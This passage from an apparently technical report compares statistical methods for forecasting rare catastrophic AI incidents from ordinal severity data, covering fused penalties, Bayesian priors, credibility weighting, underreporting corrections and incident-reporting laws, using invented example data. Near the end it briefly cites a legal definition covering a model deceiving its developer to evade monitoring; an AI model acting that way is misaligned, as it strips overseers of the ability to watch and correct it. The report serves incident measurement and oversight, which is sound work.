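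Tutz and Gertheiss also briefly proposed a penalty on absolute differences, but for models of survival time, where it could identify when an effect changes. Faletto and Bien developed the idea for rare outcomes and proved that it works under stated conditions.

Pößnecker and Tutz use a group penalty, which is proportional to the square root of the sum of a factor's squared differences. It either makes all of a factor's slopes equal or lets them all differ. In the running example, with no other penalty, all three slopes would become equal at about 5.1, and no two would fuse before that. The top slope can therefore stay separate at penalties that would fuse it in PRESTO. But if write access really had the same slope at boundaries 1 and 2 and a different one at boundary 3, the group penalty could not represent this exactly.

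The semi-parallel model of Wurm and colleagues splits each slope into a shared part and a departure at each boundary. The penalty on the departures is λ times the sum of their absolute values. A second setting, ρ, controls the penalty on the shared part. When ρ is zero, the penalty shrinks the model towards an ordinary proportional odds fit without shrinking the shared parts towards zero.

With three boundaries and steadily rising slopes, penalising departures from a shared value gives the same total as penalising differences between neighbours. The two methods differ more on a five-level scale such as MIT's, which has four boundaries. Slopes of 1, 1, 2 and 2 change only once between neighbours, so the fused penalty is 1, but at least two of them differ from any shared value, so the semi-parallel penalty is 2. For slopes of 1, 2, 1 and 1, the fused penalty is 2 and the semi-parallel penalty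 is 1. The fused penalty is therefore the better choice if an effect changes at some severity and stays changed, and the semi-parallel model is better if one boundary is an exception.

Stival, Andreella and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Impact of Environment on Health in Italy*, applied the semi-parallel model to survey answers on a three-level scale. They used 20% of the data to choose λ and ρ and the rest for estimation and a bootstrap, so that the same answers did not both select the penalty and measure its uncertainty. With thousands of respondents, they still had enough data for estimation, but the same split would remove two of the ten catastrophes in the invented data set from the estimation. They also chose a smaller ρ than the best-scoring one, because predictions worsened sharply when λ and ρ were both large.

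### Priors on the differences

A Bayesian analyst can replace the penalty with a prior on how far the slope at each boundary departs from a common one. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (Turner, Bramante and Murray, 2025) does this for clinical trials. Its model has a separate departure term for each boundary after the first, with a normal prior whose standard deviation is 100. This prior is almost flat on the log-odds scale, so it barely pulls the slopes together. It suits a trial with many patients at each level, but with ten catastrophes it would give much the same result as a separate regression.

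A narrower prior gives the kind of compromise that PRESTO aims for and also provides an interval. Take the common slope of 1.334 as known and the separate estimate at boundary 3, 1.794, as normally distributed with a standard error of 0.65. The result depends on the standard deviation of the prior:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Prior 95% range for the top multiplier, relative to the common one | Estimated multiplier at boundary 3 | 95% interval |
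|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | within a factor of 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 to 7.0 |
| 0.7 | within a factor of 3.9 | 4.9 | 1.9 to 12 |
| 100 | practically unlimited | 6.0 | 1.7 to 21 |

The intervals differ because the analyst's assumptions differ, and a reader can see and dispute those assumptions. PRESTO requires a similar judgement, but it is harder to see because it is expressed through λ. Penalising the absolute differences between neighbouring slopes gives the same estimate as putting a Laplace prior (a sharply pointed distribution centred on zero) on those differences and taking the peak of the posterior. An nλ of 4 corresponds to assuming that neighbouring slopes typically differ by about 0.25, which changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.3.

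*A Unified Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Ordinal, Survival, and Density Regression* (Alam and Linero, 2025) allows for more complicated effects by adding up many small decision trees, which can split incidents by risk factor or by severity level. The prior makes splits on severity unlikely, so the model shrinks towards the same effect at every severity level unless the data support something else. It models each step up in severity conditional on having reached the level below, so the boundaries between levels cannot cross.

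Unlike proportional odds, the common effect in their model requires the probability of passing each boundary with write access to equal the probability without it raised to some power, which is the same at every boundary. Fitting that power at boundary 1 of the invented data predicts 51 catastrophes with write access, when there were six. Reversing the order of the severity levels changes the prediction to about three. Anyone applying the model to incidents should therefore check which common effect it shrinks towards.

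### Forcing equal slopes at the rarest boundaries

For very rare levels, Faletto and Bien suggest the simpler option of requiring the slopes at the last few boundaries to be exactly equal and letting only the earlier ones differ. They reason that the data at those last boundaries may be too scarce for separate slopes to improve the estimate, even with a penalty.

In the running example, boundaries 2 and 3 would share a slope, so both would have a multiplier of about 4.2, with an interval close to the 3.1 to 5.5 at boundary 2. PRESTO gives nearly the same answer for any nλ between 0.9 and 5.8, but forcing the slopes to be equal makes the assumption explicit that a risk factor has the same effect on whether an incident is severe as on whether it is catastrophic. The estimated effect on catastrophes then depends on the 200 incidents at level 3 or higher, and the 8,000 minor incidents no longer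 dominate it. With so few catastrophes, this is probably the most defensible version of the fused approach.

They also suggest changing which boundary's slopes the penalty pulls towards zero. PRESTO uses boundary 1, which makes sense when the levels become steadily rarer, as in the invented data. If an analyst added near misses as a new lowest level, and there were so many that few incidents passed the first boundary, the most evenly divided boundary might be further up the scale. The penalty could then pull that boundary's slopes towards zero and apply to the differences between neighbouring boundaries in both directions from it.

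## Testing the fused estimate against simpler ones

The running example has only ten catastrophes, too few to show whether PRESTO's estimates are closer to the truth than a simpler model's. That comparison requires either simulated data, for which the true probabilities are known, or later outcomes to check against earlier forecasts. PRESTO has been tested in simulations, but someone would still have to test it on later AI incidents.

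### Simulated data

Faletto and Bien simulated 700 data sets in each of ten settings. Every data set had 2,500 observations, ten features and four levels. About half of the observations fell in level 1 and most of the rest in level 2.

In six of the settings, each slope at boundary 1 was either 0.5 or zero. At each later boundary, a slope either stayed the same or changed by 0.5 in either direction. The probability of a change was 1/2 in three of these settings and 1/3 in the other three. In the remaining four settings, the slopes and their changes were random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Every slope therefore changed from each boundary to the next, contrary to PRESTO's assumption that most changes are zero.

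They fitted three models to each data set: PRESTO, proportional odds, and a logistic regression for the top level alone. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated top-level probabilities in millionths, so 98.7 means 9.87 × 10⁻⁵.

| Chance that a slope changes | Top-level share | Expected top-level observations | PRESTO | Logistic regression | Proportional odds | PRESTO against proportional odds |
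|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1.17% | 29 | 98.7 | 125 | 166 | −41% |
| One in two | 0.71% | 18 | 52.2 | 88.9 | 75.0 | −30% |
| One in two | 0.43% | 11 | 26.3 | 72.1 | 31.7 | −17% |
| One in three | 1.00% | 25 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 86.2 | −30% |
| One in three | 0.61% | 15 | 30.3 | 69.0 | 36.4 | −17% |
| One in three | 0.37% | 9 | 14.0 | 56.6 | 14.9 | −6% |
| Certain | 1.60% | 40 | 113 | 135 | 185 | −39% |
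| Certain | 0.99% | 25 | 58.2 | 92.5 | 85.3 | −32% |
| Certain | 0.62% | 16 | 28.6 | 65.1 | 34.3 | −17% |
| Certain | 0.36% | 9 | 13.3 | 53.6 | 14.3 | −7% |

PRESTO has the lowest average error in every setting, but its lead over proportional odds shrinks as the top level becomes rarer. With about nine top-level observations, close to the ten catastrophes in the running example, relaxing the proportional odds assumption reduces the error by only 6% or 7%. Its lead over logistic regression grows, from 21% to 64% in the first three rows. When the top level is very rare, nearly all the benefit comes from using information from the lower levels, which proportional odds already does.

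Even the best estimates are imprecise. When 0.37% of observations are in the top level, PRESTO's root mean squared error is 0.37 percentage points, as large as the average probability. Judging from the simulation's settings, a forecast that ignored the features and gave every observation the same average probability would have a mean squared error of roughly 20 millionths, far lower than logistic regression's 56.6 millionths.

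The simulations cover only modest departures from proportional odds. With ten features, larger changes in slope would make the boundaries cross, and Faletto and Bien redrew any changes that produced a negative probability. If write access had a true multiplier of 4.2 at boundary 2 and 15 at boundary 3, its slope would rise by 1.3 between them, more than twice the largest change they simulated. PRESTO might do much better than proportional odds in that case, or its penalty might still fuse the two slopes.

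In the two settings where the penalty on squared differences was also tried, its error was 62.5 against PRESTO's 60.5 with 1.00% of observations in the top level, and 117 against 98.7 with 1.17%. Both settings favour PRESTO because many of the true differences are exactly zero. They also have at least 25 top-level observations each, so the results don't show which penalty is better with ten.

### Soup tasting and prediabetes

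Faletto and Bien's first real data set contains 1,847 answers from people who tasted soups and said whether each was a familiar product or a new one, and how sure they were. The answers fall into six ordered categories. The category of interest, being sure that the soup was the familiar product, contains 228 answers, or 12%. Faletto and Bien fitted each model to a random 90% of the data, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this 350 times.

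Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers had to estimate the error. They sorted the test answers by predicted probability, divided them into ten equal groups, and averaged the squared difference between each prediction and the observed share in its group. The estimated error was 0.0096 for PRESTO, 0.0135 for proportional odds and 0.0157 for logistic regression.

These figures are less convincing than they look. Each group has only 18 or 19 answers, about two of them in the category of interest, so its observed share varies a lot by chance. A constant forecast of 12% would score about 0.006, better than all three models. Flat predictions score well on this measure, and PRESTO's penalty makes its predictions flatter.

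The second data set covers 3,059 patients, all of whom eventually developed diabetes. Faletto and Bien classified each patient by their status just before a cutoff age, as non-diabetic, prediabetic or diabetic, and varied the cutoff from 30 to 65 to make diabetes rarer or more common. PRESTO had the lowest estimated error at all eight cutoffs. At age 30, when 0.92% of patients had diabetes, the estimated errors were 0.0009 for PRESTO, 0.0092 for proportional odds and 0.0096 for logistic regression.

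An error of 0.0092 means that the estimate is typically off by nearly ten percentage points, which is implausibly large for an outcome that fewer than 1% of patients had. At cutoffs of 60 and 65, all three errors exceed 0.25, the worst score that a constant forecast of 50% could get. The comparison therefore deserves little weight, and neither data set concerns AI.

A related method has also done well on medical data. *Common Event Tethering to Improve Prediction of Rare Clinical Events* (Lanners, Weng and colleagues, 2024) predicts a rare outcome together with a more common one that may share its causes. The two outcomes don't have to be steps on one scale. The paper reports better predictions of rare cardiovascular complications in preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, and of autism from health records. An analyst could use the same idea to share information between types of AI harm that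 have no common severity scale.

### What happens when proportional odds fails

Faletto and Bien measured errors in estimated probabilities, but not whether a model's intervals contain the true value. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*. They simulated 1,000 trials in each of 162 scenarios. Each trial had two treatment groups, between 1,500 and 10,000 patients, and three, seven or eleven outcome categories.

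When proportional odds held, or the slopes varied only slightly around a common value, the proportional odds model had the lowest mean squared error at every boundary. Its bias was negligible and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Separate logistic regressions were also nearly unbiased but had larger errors at the ends of the scale, where fewer patients fell.

The results changed when the treatment affected only the highest boundary. With many categories and a true multiplier of 1.5 at that boundary, the proportional odds model's 95% intervals for the multiplier contained the true value almost 0% of the time. Intervals from models that let the top slope differ contained it between 93.8% and 96% of the time. The common slope's narrow interval could also miss the true effect on catastrophes in the running example.

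Selman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters less on scales with few categories, and that a proportional odds model may then be acceptable even if its assumption fails. This advice may not apply to AI incidents. Even on the eleven-category scale, the rarest category held about 3% of the control group, so every boundary had a fair amount of data, but only 0.1% of incidents in the invented data pass boundary 3.

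Their flexible model, with separate slopes that were barely pulled toward each other, did well when every category had enough patients. It failed on data from a COVID-19 trial in which some categories were empty or nearly so. They also tried narrower priors on the differences between slopes, which introduced bias when the true slopes differed. PRESTO has the same kind of bias, but its random errors are smaller.

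### A test on later AI incidents

Incident forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields, but Sidhu and colleagues find that work on AI incidents still mainly identifies patterns and causes. Mengesha and colleagues found no validated method for comparing AI incident data over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* made one of the few forecasts, projecting 0.8 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026. Its 95% interval ran from −0.9 to 2.5, although a count cannot be negative.

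To compare the models fairly, an analyst would fit each one to incidents up to a fixed date and forecast the next period. The analyst should choose the severity scale, the risk factors and the strength of the penalty before seeing the later data, and should wait for late reports before scoring the forecasts. In the autonomous-vehicle data, incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened.

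A second version of the test would leave out all incidents from one system or developer, fit the models to the rest and predict the incidents left out. Incidents involving the same system share causes, so a random split would put near-copies of the same failure in both the fitting data and the test data. An operator about to deploy a new system needs to know how well the model works for systems that weren't in the fitting data.

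The later record must also be reasonably complete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the AI Incident Database's monthly count of autonomous-vehicle incidents with the collision reports that California requires by law. The correlation was only 0.12, and it never exceeded 0.20 when one series was shifted by up to six months. A model scored against the database could therefore do well by predicting media coverage, even if it predicted crashes badly. Where mandatory reports exist, the analyst should score the model against those.

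PRESTO should compete against simple forecasts as well as other regressions. Suppose the next 10,000 reports come from the earlier scenario in which 60% of reports involve write access:

| Method | Forecast catastrophes |
|---|---|
| Raw count: the same number as last time | 10 |
| Fixed ratio: one for every 800 minor incidents | 9 |
| Proportional odds | 17 |
| PRESTO, with equal slopes at boundaries 2 and 3 | 18 |
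| Separate slopes | 20 |

The fixed ratio gives the lowest forecast because incidents with write access are less likely to be minor. The expected number of minor incidents falls from 8,000 to 7,000, so the forecast for catastrophes falls too, even though the deployments become more dangerous.

An analyst can compare the methods by scoring each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the count that occurred. Each forecast should be a full distribution that includes the uncertainty in its estimates, so that the score penalises overconfident methods.

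### How many catastrophes the test needs

Suppose two methods predict different rates, one r times the other. The analyst wants a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning a 5% chance of rejecting the lower rate if it is true and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the higher one is. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever its mean, so the square roots of the two expected counts must differ by (1.645 + 0.842)/2, or 1.24. The expected count at the lower rate must therefore be about

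(1.24 / (√r − 1))²

If catastrophes at the lower rate arrive at five a year, as when ten take two years, the test needs:

| Higher rate relative to the lower | Expected catastrophes at the lower rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 | about 2 years |
| 1.5 times | 31 | 6 years |
| 1.25 times | 111 | 22 years |

To test for a doubled rate, the analyst would reject the lower rate on seeing 15 or more catastrophes. The exact Poisson probability of seeing that many is 4% if the expected number is 9 and 79% if it is 18.

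In the scenario above, one further batch of 10,000 reports would therefore nearly be enough to decide between the fixed ratio's forecast of 9 and proportional odds' forecast of 17. Detecting a true multiplier of 15 at boundary 3, which would raise the expected number from 17 to 25, would take about four and a half years. The forecasts from proportional odds and PRESTO are so close that separating them would take thousands of catastrophes, so an operator could not feasibly use a test of this kind to choose between them.

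Even these figures are optimistic. If incidents cluster so that the variance of the count is twice its mean, the test needs twice as many catastrophes. All the forecasts are also based on the same ten catastrophes, so if that number was unusually low or high, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

Comparing the shares of later catastrophes in the two kinds of deployment avoids the second problem. In the scenario, proportional odds predicts that 85% of them will involve write access, while the fixed ratio predicts 51%. About eleven catastrophes are enough to distinguish these predictions with the same power. A change in reporting that affects both kinds of deployment equally would not affect the comparison.

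An analyst can test the method sooner by checking its forecasts of all incidents at level 3 or higher. The invented data contain 200 of these, so at the same pace nine would arrive in about five weeks. A method that fails this test probably shouldn't be trusted to forecast catastrophes, but one that passes could still be wrong about the last boundary.

### Credibility weighting

Insurers have long had to set prices for customers with few past claims. Their standard solution, credibility weighting, blends a group's own claim rate with the rate of a wider pool:

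blended rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × pooled rate, where Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the group's exposure. K is the variance of a group's results from one unit of exposure to the next, divided by the variance of true rates between groups. A group's own record therefore counts for more when the group has more exposure, or when true rates differ greatly between groups.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 Waymo crashes of all severities between June 2025 and April 2026. The pooled rate is 5.59 crashes per million miles.

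| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Weight Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, the exposure at which a city's own record would get half the weight. This is surprisingly high for cities with so many crashes. If the counts had only Poisson variation, and the cities' true rates had a standard deviation of half their mean, every weight would exceed 0.9. Jang instead measured how much each city's rate varied between software versions and quarters. The records of AI systems that change with every update may need similarly low weights, because last year's incidents came from a somewhat different system.

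The same formula works for catastrophes. With Poisson counts, we can measure w in expected incidents, and K is 1/τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates relative to their mean. If τ is 0.7, K is about 2. At the pooled share of 0.1%, we would expect two catastrophes among the 2,000 reports with write access, so Z is about a half. The blended share is therefore 0.20%, halfway between the group's own 0.30% and the pooled 0.1%. For wider write access, the forecast is 14 catastrophes with credibility weighting and 17 with proportional odds.

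Credibility weighting gives the lower forecast because it uses catastrophes from other deployments and ignores minor incidents, which pulls the write access estimate towards no effect, whereas proportional odds pulls it towards the effect seen at boundary 1. Credibility weighting is safer if minor and catastrophic incidents have different causes, but it loses any information in the 8,000 minor reports.

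An analyst can also combine the two by using the ordinal model's forecast as the pooled rate. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 catastrophes for a developer that then has two. With K = 2, the developer's own record gets a weight of 0.2, and the blended estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 catastrophes. This accounts for differences between developers that the risk factors miss, without relying entirely on two events.

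Jang tested several models by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A single rate for all cities had a total log score of −133, where higher is better. A model that allowed cities to differ at random scored −28. Three models were more elaborate, borrowing more from similar cities, and scored about −30. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting the advantage of the best similarity measure with 80% power would take about twelve cities, even if that measure were correct. More crashes in the same four cities would not make up for having too few cities. A test that leaves out AI developers would likewise need many developers, however many incidents each one has.

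Comparing a complicated model with a simple average can also reveal mistakes in the model. Jang's median forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver, where the model had no local data, were 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, although all four existing cities had rates of at least 2.9. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which raises the model's rate about sixfold for the version involved in nearly all the recorded crashes.

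## Correcting for unreported incidents and computing a rate

The forecasts so far count catastrophes per 10,000 reports, but an operator or insurer needs a rate per task, mile or conversation. To calculate that rate, an analyst must know how much use produced the reports and what fraction of incidents were reported. A table of reports contains neither.

### From shares to a rate

For deployments of several kinds g, the rate of severe incidents per unit of exposure is

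Σ_g (share of exposure in g) × (incidents per unit of exposure in g) × P(severe, given an incident in g)

The ordinal model supplies the last factor. The other two come from usage records.

Suppose the 10,000 invented reports came from 90 million agent tasks, 80 million without write access and 10 million with it, and that people reported every incident. The incident rates are then 100 and 200 per million tasks. Multiplying them by the proportional odds model's fitted shares, 0.064% and 0.245%, gives 0.064 and 0.49 catastrophes per million tasks. The overall rate is

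(8/9) × 0.064 + (1/9) × 0.49 = 0.11 per million

This is just the ten observed catastrophes divided by 90 million tasks, but the formula also works for a different mix. In the earlier scenario, 6,000 of the next 10,000 reports involved write access. At the same incident rates, the 10,000 reports would come from 40 million tasks without write access and 30 million with it. The catastrophe rate would be 0.25 per million, more than double the old rate. The forecast count would rise less, from 10 to 17, because the same number of reports would come from fewer tasks.

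Without knowing exposure, the number of tasks each kind of deployment handled, an analyst can't tell from the table of reports whether write access makes a catastrophe more likely per task. Six of the ten catastrophes involved write access, so deployments with write access have a higher rate only if they handled less than 60% of the tasks. If they handled 80 million of the 90 million tasks, their rate would be 0.075 catastrophes per million tasks, compared with 0.4 for the other deployments.

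### Measuring exposure

Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing the measure of exposure in advance by asking how many harmful events happen per period among specified subjects with a specified opportunity for harm. The rate's numerator and denominator then cover the same systems, places and dates.

Their estimates for autonomous vehicles show how hard this can be even where crash reports are mandatory. US federal records contain 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage but no injury. Dividing by the miles driven, about 57 million in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, gives 9.4 and 5.4 crashes per million miles.

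The crash counts come from a regulator and may include some crashes more than once, but the mileage is much less certain. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between an industry association's running totals. For 2025, they estimated from Waymo's announcements that its cars had driven a total of 170 million miles by December, then scaled this up to the whole industry using Waymo's share. They calculated that share by averaging Waymo's 49% of the industry's miles and its 68% of the industry's crash reports. The crash figure is a valid estimate of Waymo's share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. Using 49% alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68% alone about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 figure, so the evidence that the rate fell is fairly convincing, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

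Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for chatbots is weaker. They measure exposure as the number of US conversations in which a user seeks support about suicide or self-harm, roughly 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate how many replies encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they multiplied exposure by the failure rates of OpenAI's models in tests on difficult conversations, which gave 2.4 million and 4 million. Dividing these estimates by exposure only recovers the failure rates, 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, which may not hold for ordinary conversations or for other companies' chatbots. To learn something new about the rate, an analyst needs a count of harmful replies that doesn't depend on the exposure estimate.

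### When people report severe incidents more often

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope. If each filter lets through 60% of the incidents that reach it, only about 5% pass all six. Severe incidents presumably get through more easily.

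Suppose the reporting probabilities are 5%, 20%, 60% and 100% for levels 1 to 4 of the invented data. Dividing each count of reports by its reporting probability gives the estimated number of incidents:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting probability | 5% | 20% | 60% | 100% | |
| Without write access | 136,000 | 5,500 | 160 | 4 | 141,664 |
| With write access | 24,000 | 3,500 | 157 | 6 | 27,663 |
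| All | 160,000 | 9,000 | 317 | 10 | 169,327 |

Correcting for unreported incidents lowers the share of incidents that are catastrophic from 0.1% to 0.006%, about 17-fold. It raises the number of incidents per task by the same factor, so the number of catastrophes stays at ten per 90 million tasks. The share and the incident rate therefore need to be corrected together or not at all. Multiplying the corrected share by the uncorrected incident rate would predict 0.6 catastrophes where there were ten, and the opposite mistake would predict 169.

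The effect on slopes depends on the model. Let r_k be the reporting probability at level k, and p_k(x) the true probability that an incident with risk factors x ends there. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a report is at level k is

r_k p_k(x) / Σ_h r_h p_h(x)

In the adjacent-category model, the denominator cancels:

reported odds of level k + 1 against level k = (r_(k+1) / r_k) × p_(k+1)(x) / p_k(x)

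On the log-odds scale, unequal reporting adds the constant log(r_(k+1)/r_k) to the intercept and does not change the slope. In the example, the constants are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.51, and the multipliers for write access are 3.6, 1.5 and 1.5 with or without the correction. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* gives the two-level version of this result, which medical researchers rely on when they deliberately recruit more sick people than healthy ones. It adds that researchers can recover the true intercept only if they know the ratio of the selection probabilities.

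The proportional odds model compares all the levels above a boundary with all the levels below it, so the reporting probabilities don't cancel:

reported odds of passing boundary k = (A_k(x) / B_k(x)) × true odds of passing boundary k

A_k(x) is the average reporting probability of incidents above boundary k, and B_k(x) is the average for those below it. Both can vary with x because deployments differ in their mix of severity levels on each side of the boundary. For example, moderate incidents make up a larger share of the incidents below boundary 2 in deployments with write access. People therefore report 6.9% of the incidents below that boundary in these deployments, compared with 5.6% in others. The additional reports make write access look less dangerous than it is.

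| Boundary | Multiplier from the reports | Corrected multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.78 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 6.02 | 7.68 |

The corrected multipliers rise more steeply with severity. Selective reporting can thus make data look closer to proportional odds than the incidents really are.

Weighting each report by the inverse of its reporting probability corrects for unreported incidents. If 5% of minor incidents and all catastrophic ones are reported, each minor report counts as 20 incidents and each catastrophic report as one. In one simulation by Mitani and colleagues, 80% of people were at the lowest of five levels, but the sample contained equal numbers from each level. Proportional odds slopes were about a third too small without weights and within about 2% of the true values with them.

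The weights also affect the standard errors. Software that treats the weights as real incidents would give the slope at boundary 1 a standard error of 0.022 instead of the correct 0.056. Mitani and colleagues avoid this mistake with a formula from survey statistics.

In the invented data, a weighted proportional odds model has a common multiplier of about 3.7. It assigns 4.2 of the ten catastrophes to deployments with write access, compared with 4.9 before the correction, so their estimated rate falls from 0.49 to 0.42 per million tasks. If only boundaries 2 and 3 have to share a slope, the correction changes the estimate less, from 5.1 catastrophes to 5.0, because that slope doesn't depend on how minor incidents compare with moderate ones.

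### When reporting also depends on the deployment

Mitani and colleagues set their own sampling probabilities, so they knew them, and the probabilities depended only on the outcome. For AI incidents, the probabilities of being reported are probably unknown and probably depend on more than the outcome. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases are most likely to include dramatic, consumer-facing harms to English speakers in regulated sectors. An analyst might also put sector, country and type of user in the model as risk factors.

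If people reported incidents from one kind of deployment twice as often at every severity level, the share of its incidents at each level would still be right and only its incident rate would be wrong. But if nearly every catastrophe is reported, reporting can differ between deployments only at the lower levels, and such a difference distorts the slopes in every ordinal model.

Suppose companies that grant write access keep better logs and report 10% of their minor incidents, while others report 5%. The corrected multiplier at boundary 1 would be 7.3 instead of 3.7. If instead those companies' agents work out of customers' sight and only 2.5% of their minor incidents are reported, the multiplier would be 1.8. At 1.4%, write access would have no effect on whether an incident gets past level 1. All these cases produce the same table of reports, so fitting an ordinal model to it can't show which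 one is true.

The estimated catastrophe rate per task is much less sensitive to the reporting rate for minor incidents. As that reporting rate varies from 2.5% to 10% for incidents with write access, the weighted proportional odds model's estimate only moves from 0.40 to 0.45 catastrophes per million tasks. With fewer estimated minor incidents, the multiplier is higher but the incident rate is lower, and the two changes nearly cancel. Because most incidents are minor, the model in effect divides the ten catastrophes in proportion to the number of incidents that pass boundary 1.

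Errors in the reporting rate for moderate incidents don't cancel in this way. If people reported 40% of the moderate incidents with write access instead of 20%, the estimated catastrophe rate would fall to 0.26 per million. If they reported 10%, it would rise to 0.61 per million.

An operator with complete logs could measure these reporting probabilities by grading a random sample of tasks. Finding about 100 moderate incidents, enough for a relative error of 10%, would require grading about 290,000 tasks with write access, or 1.5 million tasks without it. Only an automated grader could read that many, and one that wrongly flagged one task in 200 would add 1,450 false incidents to the first sample, so people would have to check everything it flagged.

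Outsiders can sometimes estimate the total by comparing two sources instead. If one source lists 200 incidents, another lists 300, and 60 appear in both, the second source includes 30% of the incidents in the first. If the sources are independent, the second source also includes about 30% of all incidents, so the true total is about 1,000. News-based databases are not independent, because a newsworthy incident is likely to appear in all of them, so this method would probably underestimate the total.

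Some industries have estimated what share of their incidents get reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, whose main reporting system is supplemented by at least ten others. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents, so an operator who counted only automated alerts could miss a large share.

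### Media reports compared with mandatory ones

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days and disclose their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found little correlation between these reports and the AI Incident Database's monthly counts, which are based on news coverage. The paper also proposes three corrections to the database's counts.

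**Reporting delay.** The study fits a curve to the time between incidents and reports, then scales up recent months' counts to allow for reports still to come. On the fitted curve, about 59% of incidents appear within 30 days, so a month-old count needs multiplying by 1.7. The method assumes that delay doesn't depend on severity. If severe incidents reach the news sooner, they will be overrepresented in recent data even after this correction.

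The database has 39 vehicle incidents from December 2020 to November 2024. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California over that period, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. This is less than a fifth of the 9.4 crashes per million miles that Mengesha and colleagues found in federal records for 2024. The comparison is rough because some of the 39 incidents happened outside California and the two rates cover different periods.

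For deepfakes, the study includes Google search interest in its regression to separate changes in harm from changes in publicity. The estimated effect of publicity was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.121). Adjusting for searches could also remove part of the harm the analyst wants to measure, because a severe incident causes both searches and news stories. The study makes no such adjustment for vehicles, on the grounds that surges of attention after crashes are brief.

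The study then assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using the number of incidents and its recent trend. It did this separately for the news-based and the mandatory records. Over 85 months, the two agreed 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

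Much of the disagreement comes from gaps in the news-based record. It had no incidents in 46 of the months, while the mandatory record was never in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The two records can move in opposite directions. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the California data dropped to nearly zero, while the news-based count rose because coverage surged.

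A kappa of 0.062 is strong evidence against using news-based counts as the incident rate in the formula, at least for vehicles. It is weaker evidence against using them to estimate slopes, because the study compared the timing of incidents, not their severity. If journalists underreport minor crashes equally in every kind of deployment, an adjacent-category model could still recover the slopes from their reports.

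### What reporting laws add to the data

Mandatory reporting should bring the reporting probability close to 100%, but most AI laws require it only for the worst incidents. If a law covered only levels 3 and 4 of the invented data, a regulator would receive 200 reports instead of 10,000. Only the boundary between severe and catastrophic would remain. The multiplier for crossing it has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 5.6, and the regulator would have no reports of minor incidents to make that estimate more precise.

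The main EU and US duties in December 2026 are:

| Duty | Reportable events | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | Main obligations for these systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of the most capable models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
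| New York RAISE Act | The same events as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Specified crashes of vehicles with automated driving | Since 2021 |

The postponement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. An analyst should expect few reports under the reporting duty for high-risk systems before the other obligations begin, whatever the duty's formal start date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the amendments do not defer duties that already apply to general-purpose models. Regulators are also asking about incidents directly. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

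Researchers may never see most of these reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure.

Some reportable events also don't fit a scale of actual harm. California's definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Putting such a case at the top level would mix potential and actual severity.

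The obvious solution of combining mandatory reports of severe incidents with voluntary reports of minor ones produces the unequal reporting described above, so the analyst would have to estimate the reporting probability for minor incidents. If different laws cover different sectors, that probability also depends on the deployment.

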